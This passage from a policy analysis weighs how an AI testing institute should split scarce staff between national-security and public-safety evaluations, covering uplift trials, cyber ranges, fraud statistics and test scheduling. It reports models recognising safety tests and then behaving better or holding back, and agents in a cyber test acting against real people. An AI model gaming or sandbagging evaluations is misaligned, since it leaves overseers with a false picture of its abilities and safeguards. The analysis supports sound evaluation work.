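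"Demonstrable" is an odd standard for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because only a test can demonstrate such a risk in advance. What the center may study therefore depends partly on how good its tests already are.

### Evidence on weapons and hacking

The Active Site laboratory trial, whose result surprised most forecasters, shows how difficult such a demonstration can be. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes it in full. Participants, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Staff gave them goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of transfer, but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed their samples did not know who had used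 AI.

People with AI were no more likely than the others to finish all three core tasks, but only nine people finished all three, so the trial had little chance of finding a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

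Participants with AI tended to make more partial progress. Of those with AI, 69 percent completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this pooled analysis only because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

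An official could take the trial as a warning or as reassurance. The models date from mid-2025 and often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, an error that newer biology systems make less often. But the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

The evidence on hacking is stronger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model completed an average of 16 steps.

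A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the network in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. No model had finished that simulation before. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that a model can improve noticeably between versions without a new release. A testing team therefore has to budget for repeat tests of the same model.

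These simulated networks had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Skeptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe, a point Epoch AI set out to examine. But a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about such a rare event, and by December a newer model had passed the institute's hardest cyber test.

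The pace of AI progress makes planning difficult. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded even that trend. The figures are uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks would take a human eight hours or more. But even at the slower rate, the length of tasks models can complete could double in the time a government takes to hire someone to test them.

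### Evidence on fraud, abuse imagery and emotional dependence

Public safety figures measure harms that have already happened. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first in its 25-year history to include a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The bureau received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, close to the $929 million it recorded for romance and confidence scams.

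PPC Land reports totals of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. AI-linked complaints therefore made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of losses, and their average loss was about twice the overall average.

The FBI said these figures might be too low, which is plausible because victims can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote a message. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams cost $8.6 billion, and that the bureau confirmed the use of AI in only $632 million of that. Even a perfect count would not show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI, which officials need to know.

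Reports of AI-linked child sexual exploitation have grown much faster. NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports, received 4,700 in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. But NCMEC says that 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained no information that anyone could act on. An official who allocated staff by the total would therefore have been responding largely to one company's reports. The remaining reports, about 400,000, are still roughly 85 times the 2023 figure. More than 12,000 of them concerned abuse material in the data that developers use to train models.

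NCMEC counts more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, recorded a 26,385 percent rise in AI-generated abuse videos in a year, according to hejnu.ug. A percentage that large usually means the starting number was tiny, so officials can learn more from it about the direction of the problem than about its size. The severity is easier to interpret, since nearly two-thirds of the material fell into the worst legal category.

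Self-harm and emotional dependence leave fewer records. People don't report their own dependence on a chatbot to the police, and a suicide that follows months of conversation with one may be recorded in official statistics like any other. The best evidence is in the developer's logs, and the developer usually decides what to publish.

Even a low rate of harmful dependence on a widely used chatbot would affect many people. In a hypothetical case with 300 million weekly users, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 300,000 people. Testing the model wouldn't tell an official whether the true rate was ten times higher or lower.

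### Persuasion belongs to both classes

An AI model that is good at changing people's minds would be useful to both a foreign propaganda office and a romance scammer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. Several of these researchers work at UK AISI, so the institute was still studying influence on the public more than a year after it changed its name.

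In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI model or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had voted on which policies to argue, had been preparing for weeks and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a second experiment, two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

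The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones.

In the last experiment, people talked to an AI model or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

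These effects mostly faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision about donating was undetectable after about four and a half months.

Because the persuasive effect faded in these results, persuasive AI looks more immediately useful for fraud than for lasting political influence. A foreign state that wants to change a country's politics needs opinions to last, or has to keep talking to people until they vote, whereas a fraudster needs the victim to stay convinced only until the money has gone. But people in a paid study were giving away pennies from a bonus, which is far from handing their savings to a stranger.

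### Harms to test for and harms to count

A government can learn about fraud by counting its victims. For an engineered pandemic, it has to rely on tests that imitate part of the danger, because the first case might be the disaster it is trying to prevent.

Such tests are much less useful for harms that are rare in any one conversation but common across a population. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations with suicidal users (the numbers here are invented), a team that ran 1,000 test conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. It would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. If suicidal users had a million conversations a month with the chatbot, they would receive about 100 dangerous answers, which the developer could look for in its logs.

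The team could run 30,000 conversations automatically, with a second model playing the user. The results would then depend on how well that model imitated a person in distress, which the team could check only against real conversations.

Hong and colleagues could estimate what AI added because they had a control group, but they did not study real attackers. The FBI has data on real crimes, but without a control group it cannot make the same estimate. Improving the evidence on biology therefore means running larger and more realistic trials, and for fraud it means finding out what criminals could do before they had AI.

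Different organisations also hold the evidence. Developers have the conversation logs, police forces have the complaints, and NCMEC receives companies' reports of abuse material. A testing institute can use this evidence only if someone shares it. An official who can fill two posts might therefore learn more about fraud by placing analysts with the police than by hiring testers. Britain's joint team with the Home Office at least puts testers in contact with the ministry responsible for policing.

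A team can test a model's hacking ability in a simulated network before release, and RAND notes that the first real cases of misuse for hacking have already appeared. Officials can compare the two to find out whether their simulations predict real misuse. They can't do this for pandemics, so they shouldn't assume that a method that works for hacking will work there.

### Should security come first?

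Supporters of putting national security first argue that only the government can run tests that depend on secret knowledge about weapons, because companies lack that knowledge.

This argument is good for a fairly small amount of the work. UK AISI has published a description of its simulated company network, and the American center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. Supporters can correctly reply that someone with a clearance has to choose which unclassified questions to ask, but that justifies having a few cleared people on the team and doesn't show that security should get most of the staff.

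Their second argument is that some harm can't be undone. A bank can refund a stolen deposit, but nobody can recall a virus once it has begun to spread. The argument is incomplete as stated, because abused children and families bereaved by suicide also suffer permanent harm.

The more convincing argument is that society may have no chance to learn from small failures before a pandemic. After the first hundred cases of a new fraud, banks and police can change their methods before there are a hundred thousand more, but with a pandemic the first case may be the one that matters. That is a strong reason to test for pandemic risks before release, even when the evidence is poor.

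The final argument for prioritizing security is that other bodies already deal with consumer harm. Most countries have police, consumer regulators and health services, but few have a second team that can test whether a model helps with weapons.

But those bodies may have neither access to the models nor staff who understand them. A police force sees the victim of a scam and usually can't tell which model wrote the messages, if any did. The programs Kyle named for bias support research and good practice, not the testing of unreleased models. Giving the regulators their own testers may be the best answer in the long run. For now, they would be recruiting from the same small group of people as the institute, which would leave the institute with fewer testers to hire.

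Critics of the security emphasis also point out that public safety harms are already happening. The FBI counted $893 million in AI-linked losses in one year, while the case for testing biological risks still rests on trials and forecasts, so a voter might reasonably ask why the government is testing for a harm that hasn't occurred.

But a government that set its priorities by past losses alone would always start too late on new kinds of harm. Large losses also don't show that testing would reduce them, since the value of a test depends on whether its result changes a decision. For example, developers, police and scammers already know that a model can write a convincing scam message, so a test that confirms this has little value.

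Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a deeper criticism, drawing on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people, from individual risk, each person's chance of dying in a given year. He observed that autocracies and military organizations give too much weight to societal risk, while democracies use a mixture of the two.

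Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the emphasis on security is moving American AI policy toward the autocratic pattern and letting AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable, when elected bodies should decide. They also worry that tests of a model's general abilities involve no particular use and no agreed limit on failures, whereas aviation authorities approve an aircraft design against specific requirements. They warn that if armed forces accept such tests as proof of safety, the same low standard may spread to policing, energy and border control.

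Defenders of the institutes can answer that most of this criticism concerns armed forces that use AI. UK AISI mainly tests whether criminals and hostile states could misuse a model, and testing whether a model can help with weapons is not meant to show that it is reliable enough for a power station. Khlaaf and Myers West mention the institute only briefly, as a body with a similar approach, and they present the spread to civilian systems as a possibility. Their warning still applies to any minister who announces that a model has passed a security test and lets the public conclude that it is safe.

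Starr's distinction also helps here because harm at scale can look acceptable when measured per person. He suggested that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death each year. For a product with 100 million users, that limit would allow 10,000 deaths a year. An official who considers only single disasters or only the risk to each user will miss such harm, so someone has to add up the total.

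*Under the radar?*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concludes that evaluations are useful but can't establish on their own that a product built on a model is safe, according to UKAuthority's summary. Laboratory tests miss much of what happens in use, and developers can game them. The institute wants regulators to have the power to examine models and their applications, and possibly to block releases.

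This weakens the claim that a security test establishes much about safety. It also weakens the case for moving testers from weapons to consumer harms instead, because laboratory tests are most likely to miss those harms.

There is therefore a stronger case for assigning scarce testers to national security than to public safety in the weeks before a release, but that case is much weaker for staff who study a model's effects afterwards. If a government assigns nobody to study harms such as emotional dependence after release, it will know only what developers choose to publish about them.

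### Shared tests and contested staff

Much of the disagreement disappears once officials look at individual tests, because several cover both national security and public safety risks. Safeguard testing is the clearest example, since the same jailbreak might help a terrorist, a fraudster or a teenager looking for ways to hurt themselves. But a developer may protect some subjects much more heavily than others, so a jailbreak that works on one may fail on another. Testers should therefore try a successful jailbreak on several kinds of request before they report it, which takes far less time than a separate project for each.

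Hacking tests overlap almost as much, because gangs and hostile states use the same skills. In the RAND trial, most of AI's estimated effects on completing an attack were statistically insignificant. But on the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained people. If that pattern is real, AI may first increase the number of petty criminals who can carry out an attack.

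The same trial was also a rough test of safeguards. Half of the participants with AI received at least one refusal, and 40 percent of them needed three or more further attempts. The refusals slowed them down, which an official could count as a benefit against both gangs and spies.

Other work serves only national security or only public safety. A specialist in growing viruses has little to contribute to a study of lonely people's use of chatbots, and a psychologist can't run a virology trial. Making abuse imagery is a crime, so testers need legal permission or indirect methods to assess whether a model can produce it. Some of the harm also comes from tools that people have adapted to make such imagery, and a team that tests only frontier models would never see those tools.

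The next table shows how this might work for a team of 20 staff-years. All the numbers are invented.

| Work | Staff-years needed | Class of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard testing | 6 | Both |
| Hacking | 5 | Both |
| Laboratory biology | 6 | National security |
| Hidden flaws in foreign models | 3 | National security |
| Chatbots and vulnerable users | 4 | Public safety |
| Fraud data from police and banks | 2 | Public safety |

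The full list needs 26 staff-years, but the team has only 20. If the team does the shared work first, that takes 11 staff-years and leaves nine for the remaining programs, which need 15. The argument over priorities is then about how to divide those nine staff-years.

If security comes first, biology and foreign models take all nine staff-years. A minister who wanted the team to study vulnerable chatbot users would have to give up biology, which needs six staff-years, because only five would be left. Fraud data would also give public safety some work of its own and needs only two staff-years, so the team could keep biology, drop foreign models, and have one staff-year to spare. That might be a poor choice for the United States, whose center has instructions to examine foreign models, but a reasonable one for a country that can use the American results.

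The table also shows why a government's stated split can mislead. Under the security-first plan, a minister could say that the whole team worked on national security if shared work counted as security, or 45 percent of it if only the work that serves security alone counted, even though the staff would be doing the same jobs. Comparing two countries' percentages therefore requires first seeing the list of tests behind them.

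## Choosing which models to test, when and how deeply

A team that has chosen its tests also needs rules for which models to test and how much work to do on each.

### What puts a model in the queue

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is the easiest trigger to apply because the developer knows the figure before any testing. NTIA's *Recommendations*, a report from the US telecommunications agency, accepts measures of size as a first step but warns that they go out of date. An earlier executive order defined potentially dangerous models as having at least tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B fell below that threshold but beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests. Some biological design tools have only a few hundred million parameters, so a trigger set for frontier models would miss them.

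Measured capability is closer to what officials care about, and it is the basis of the American "covered frontier model" label. But someone has to test a model to measure its capability. Officials can use the developer's own scores to decide which models to test, though these may be inaccurate or incomplete. DeepSeek's figures put its V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about two months behind the American leaders, while CAISI, the American center, put it eight months behind. An official who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have tested the model sooner than necessary, which does little harm. A missing score can do more harm because officials may overlook a capable model. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, published no results on hacking or safeguards for its GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then found that the model probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any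 open-weight model at its release.

The number of users is the best trigger for testing models for harms at scale, like emotional dependence. But it misses a new model on its first day, and a dangerous model with a few dozen malicious users. It also works badly for open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines without telling anyone. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track.

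Open-weight models deserve their own trigger for testing because nobody can withdraw them after release. But most are too weak to matter, so the trigger only makes sense for those near the top in capability. Testing them also finds dangerous abilities late, since closed models have usually had them first.

The American center's mandate makes foreign origin a trigger for testing. As NIST words it, the mandate covers how widely people adopt foreign systems as well as what those systems can do. The trigger directs staff to hidden flaws that a foreign government might want, but it misses the same flaws in domestic models and in foreign models under domestic names. For example, the coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The trigger is nearly useless for Britain because almost every frontier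 model is foreign.

A reasonable rule is to screen any model that meets one of these triggers, then choose which models get more work based on the screening results and whether anyone could withdraw the model later. UK AISI did something similar in 2026 when it chose open-weight models for hacking tests because they might lead their class.

### During internal use, before release or afterwards

Testing a model while only its developer is using it gives the longest warning and covers harm that doesn't depend on a release. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents with internet access in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) refers back to this incident. But a model at this stage isn't finished, so its abilities may still change, as those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview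 did, and the safeguards that will protect the public may not exist yet. It therefore makes sense to test the model's abilities at this stage, but not to run most safeguard tests.

In the weeks before release, the model and its safeguards are nearly final, but the developer can still fix a problem or delay the release. Test results are most likely to change a decision then, so officials should assign scarce testers to this period when they have access to the model.

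Government evaluators often don't get access to a model before its release, especially from foreign developers, and then have to test it afterward. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave UK AISI and CAISI an unusual chance to test a model before its weights were public. Moonshot offered it as an online service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on July 23, four days before that deadline. The institutes ran a reduced set of tests, partly because time was short and partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall hacking score for it came from a single set of 41 tasks.

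The think tank CNAS has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, covering jailbreaks and the hijacking of agents, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release. In 72 hours, a team could run tests it had already built and try known jailbreaks. The results would help a company decide whether to install the model, as long as nobody took a clean result to mean that the model was safe.

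### Three depths of testing

Automated screening uses fixed question sets and short agent tasks, and software does most of the marking. Once the tests exist, adding another model takes little labor. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the American center and ran on about 30 models. The best models answered roughly 67 percent correctly. The test also showed that models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have harmful uses.

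To combine scores from different tests, CAISI borrows a method that examiners developed for human students. Each model *i* has an ability level θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. CAISI fits the levels to the results of 35 models and publishes them on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 14 times better.

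The method saves work because a team can estimate a model's score from a sample of the questions, as CAISI did for DeepSeek's hacking score. But a single ability level can hide the fact that a generally mediocre model is very good at one dangerous thing. CAISI now fits a separate scale for hacking, which partly solves this problem.

Agent tests with serious elicitation take far more labor, though not necessarily much computing. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for each attempt at The Last Ones, the simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that such an attempt costs about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten attempts by Opus would therefore cost less than a day of a skilled tester's time, which IFP estimates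 at $350,000 a year.

Evaluators spend their time trying different tools and prompts, and reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether the model failed or the question was faulty. IFP's plan for the American center reflects this by setting computing at only 8 percent of the amount for personnel and overheads. Small choices in testing can change a result. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the best performance from the open-weight models in its comparison, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

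The deepest assessments are expert attacks and uplift trials. In an expert attack, specialists spend weeks trying to defeat a model's safeguards or using the model against realistic targets. The private evaluator Irregular tests at several depths. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the most demanding of three test suites has the model search for unknown weaknesses in real software. Uplift trials require human participants as well as models.

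The institutes publish token limits and some running costs for their assessments, but not how much staff time they take. An official planning a quarter's work has to use their own team's records or guess.

### What fits into 30 days

Screening and ready-to-run agent tests fit easily into the American 30-day window, and safeguard tests with known jailbreaks fit too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the slower of two successful models took a median of 42.6 hours per attempt on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated network. With enough computing power, a team can run a dozen such attempts at once. In its 22 days on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested abilities, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards in both hacking and biology.

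Three weeks is long enough for experts attacking a model to find and report a serious weakness, but not to conclude that there are none, because criminals will have months to look. It is too short to run an uplift trial or build a new test. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure.

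A testing window is also of little use if the evaluator has paused its tests. After the August incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed the design of the tests. It could not resume most of its work until around October 1. If a developer had offered a model only for September, UK AISI probably could not have run those tests on it.

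### A quarter with 12 models

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team of about eight people has 100 staff-weeks in a quarter and 12 models in its queue. Screening takes one staff-week per model, agent tests take another six, and an expert attack or uplift trial takes another 30.

| Plan | Screening | Agent tests | Expert attack or trial | Staff-weeks used | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
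| Selective | 12 models | 5 models | 1 model | 72 | 28 |
| Broad | 12 models | 12 models | None | 84 | 16 |

The selective plan leaves 28 staff-weeks for unexpected releases. That is enough for screening and agent tests on four of them, at seven staff-weeks each. Testing just one at all three depths takes 37 staff-weeks, so the team would also have to drop agent tests on two of its planned models. If there are no unexpected releases, the team can use 24 of the spare staff-weeks for agent tests on four more models. It has to decide this about three weeks before the quarter ends to leave enough time for the work.

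The broad plan rules out any expert attack or trial, because 16 staff-weeks are too few. There is still a case for it, because it runs agent tests on all 12 models and so doesn't depend on screening to pick the right five. Screening will sometimes pick the wrong ones, since a model can do badly on questions and then perform well once testers give it good tools.

But if the team used the broad plan every quarter, officials would have no direct evidence of how much models help people. The selective plan is better for that reason, and the team can reduce its main weakness by giving one of the five places for agent tests to a model chosen at random from those that screening rated harmless. This would take six staff-weeks a quarter and gradually show how often the screening is wrong.

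Both plans also depend on models arriving far enough apart. In 30 days the team has about 33 staff-weeks, enough to screen four models and run agent tests on them. If five developers offer models at the same time, the team needs 35 staff-weeks and can't finish in 30 days, even with most of the quarter's budget unspent. Even fewer staff are available if some are running the uplift trial and can't leave it halfway. Officials can ask developers to spread out their releases, but a developer racing a competitor has little reason to agree.

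### How the institutes chose among Chinese models

CAISI, the American center, has concentrated on the Chinese models that seemed most capable at the time. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and then, that November, Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 that summer. CAISI didn't need the companies' cooperation because it could download the weights and run the models on servers it controlled.

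The center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro at close to screening depth. It ran nine tests across five subjects, including two tests on material that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on. The model scored 90 percent on public science questions, compared with 91 for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent, compared with 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. The wider gap with Opus 4.6 on the private test suggests that keeping such tests secret is worth the expense.

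The Decoder questioned CAISI's claim of a widening gap between the United States and China, since an independent index showed the gap holding roughly steady, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's best defense is that it committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did worst. The mix of tests could still be skewed, though. Including more mathematics, where DeepSeek nearly matched the American models, would have produced a smaller gap.

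CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in more depth. It found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it act as an agent and build working attacks on known software flaws, without malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

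The safeguard results describe GLM-5.2 as Z.ai trained it, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. The results are therefore mostly useful to businesses that want to run the model unmodified. Results on ability matter much more to officials worried about deliberate misuse, so a team short of time could drop the safeguard tests for open-weight models first.

In July 2026, UK AISI used the same two models to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far before stalling as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has only a few simulated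 networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

NTIA calls such a lag the "policymaking runway", the time a government has to act before an ability becomes impossible to withdraw. By this estimate, if closed models gain a dangerous skill in April, hospitals and power companies should plan to face open-weight models with the same skill by autumn.

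The estimate came with a warning that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Within weeks, Kimi K3's results partly resolved that uncertainty. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. That success rate is still far from matching the leading models, but an attacker can make repeated attempts. Kimi K3 also failed to take full control of the target program in any of the 41 exploit tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

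The lag also affects which models should get the expensive trials. If a team waited for a dangerous open-weight model before starting an uplift trial as long as RAND's, it would finish long after the weights had spread. If it ran the trial on the leading closed model instead, it could have an answer at about the time an open-weight model reached the same level, and screening would be enough to detect when that happened.

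### Why the same budget buys less each year

Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the cost of running a benchmark, or standard test set, was growing 3- to 18-fold a year. Under the ratio in IFP's plan, a team would spend $8 on computing for every $100 on staff and overheads. If its computing bill tripled and its total budget stayed at $108, it would have $84 left for everything else. If the bill rose 18-fold, it would be $144, more than the whole budget. In practice the team would make fewer attempts or set lower token limits, and it would then underestimate the models' capabilities.

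The rise in cost applies to testing the newest models as fully as possible, while the cost of any fixed level of ability is falling quickly. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later. Newer models aren't always more expensive. On Zero Energy, the median successful attempt cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Officials should expect to spend less on screening older and cheaper models and more on testing frontier models.

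Tests can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. In CAISI's table for GLM-5.2, five models each scored between 95 and 100 percent on three mathematics tests. Those three tests, a third of the tests in the table, added almost nothing to the comparison.

UK AISI lost its Zero Energy test this way in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that, unlike earlier simulated networks, this one had no deliberate route for attackers. The test was slightly easier than its designers intended, because a mistake in the router settings let the model reach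 protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. UK AISI still regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved them.

If four people (an invented number) had worked only on the test for those five months, it would have used about 87 staff-weeks, most of a quarter's work for the team in the example. The test still separated the new models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, so it remains useful for telling when weaker and open-weight models reach the new models' level. Old tests can be used to screen models for years after they stop being informative about the frontier, which may be the best reading of IFP's claim that good tests last for many years.

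Publishing a test's questions can make it useless, just as saturation can. Models learn from the questions and then score well without having the underlying skill, which is why Scale kept the DualChem data private. However, keeping the data private also prevents outside scientists from checking the questions.

Models are also getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company Neo Research found this improvement in DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, among others. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), the Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. A model that recognizes a test can behave better than it does in use, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are, or hold back,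 which makes it look less capable. Each result then takes more labor, because testers have to make their tests more realistic and spend more time reading what the model did.

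## Dividing the work among developers, private evaluators and government

Government testers can leave some of this work to developers, who test their own models, and to a few private evaluators, which are companies and nonprofits independent of the developer. Every test involves designing it, running it and judging the result. How much officials can safely leave to others depends on which of these jobs is involved.

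### Designing, running and judging

Designing a test means deciding what danger to look for and how a model would reveal it. For a dangerous ability, the designer has to specify the harmful outcome, who might cause it, what tools that person already has, and which obstacle the model would remove, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Running the test means connecting the model to it, supplying tools and prompts, and recording what happens. Whoever judges the results then decides whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor test, and whether the danger is large enough to warrant action.

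The American center, CAISSI, and Scale AI divided the work on the DualChem chemistry test. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and CAISSI chose the subject. Scale then had experts write the questions and tested the models on them. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that analyzing the results and making policy had to be the government's job.

DualChem also illustrates why whoever designs a test shouldn't also judge what its results mean. Scale's research lead said the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice gets from a model, but no novices took part, so the question set couldn't measure that. Scale measured how often models answered correctly (about half the time) and how often they answered at all. An official who treated those scores as a measure of uplift would give them too much weight.

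The partnership began in February 2025 and published its first test, DualChem, 20 months later. That is slow for a private company, though turnover and renaming at the center may explain some of the delay.

An outside evaluator can also review a developer's risk assessment without running its own tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence it used, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer in this position can identify bad arguments but can't easily tell when an experiment is missing.

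The jobs of designing, running and judging a test overlap. In the Oxford memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that a judge may need to know in detail how the designers built a test. Designers who have to adapt their prompts and tools to each model also need nearly as much access to it as the people who run the test. An official who contracts out the design should therefore pay for good documentation as well.

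### Nine industries and three steps

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine established inspection systems in other industries, covering civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. All are American except the system for online platforms, which is European.

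They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality:

- how much harm outsiders could suffer
- how uncertain the risk is
- how much it costs to verify a company's claims
- how sensitive the necessary information is

The other three factors are market concentration, the rarity of the skills involved, and public attention. Each factor has a rough proxy, such as auditors' salaries for the rarity of skills and the number of Google News results for public attention.

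Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, at 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43. Company accounts and radio devices had the lowest, at 1.43. Governments did more of the inspecting in highly critical industries with few companies. In aviation, officials take a large part in writing the rules, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the government checks only the auditors, partly because there are too many devices for officials to examine individually.

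From this pattern, Stein and colleagues derive three steps for deciding who should test AI:

1. **Criticality.** If it is high, the tester must be a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. A developer should choose its own auditor only when people understand the risk well and the test is standardized.
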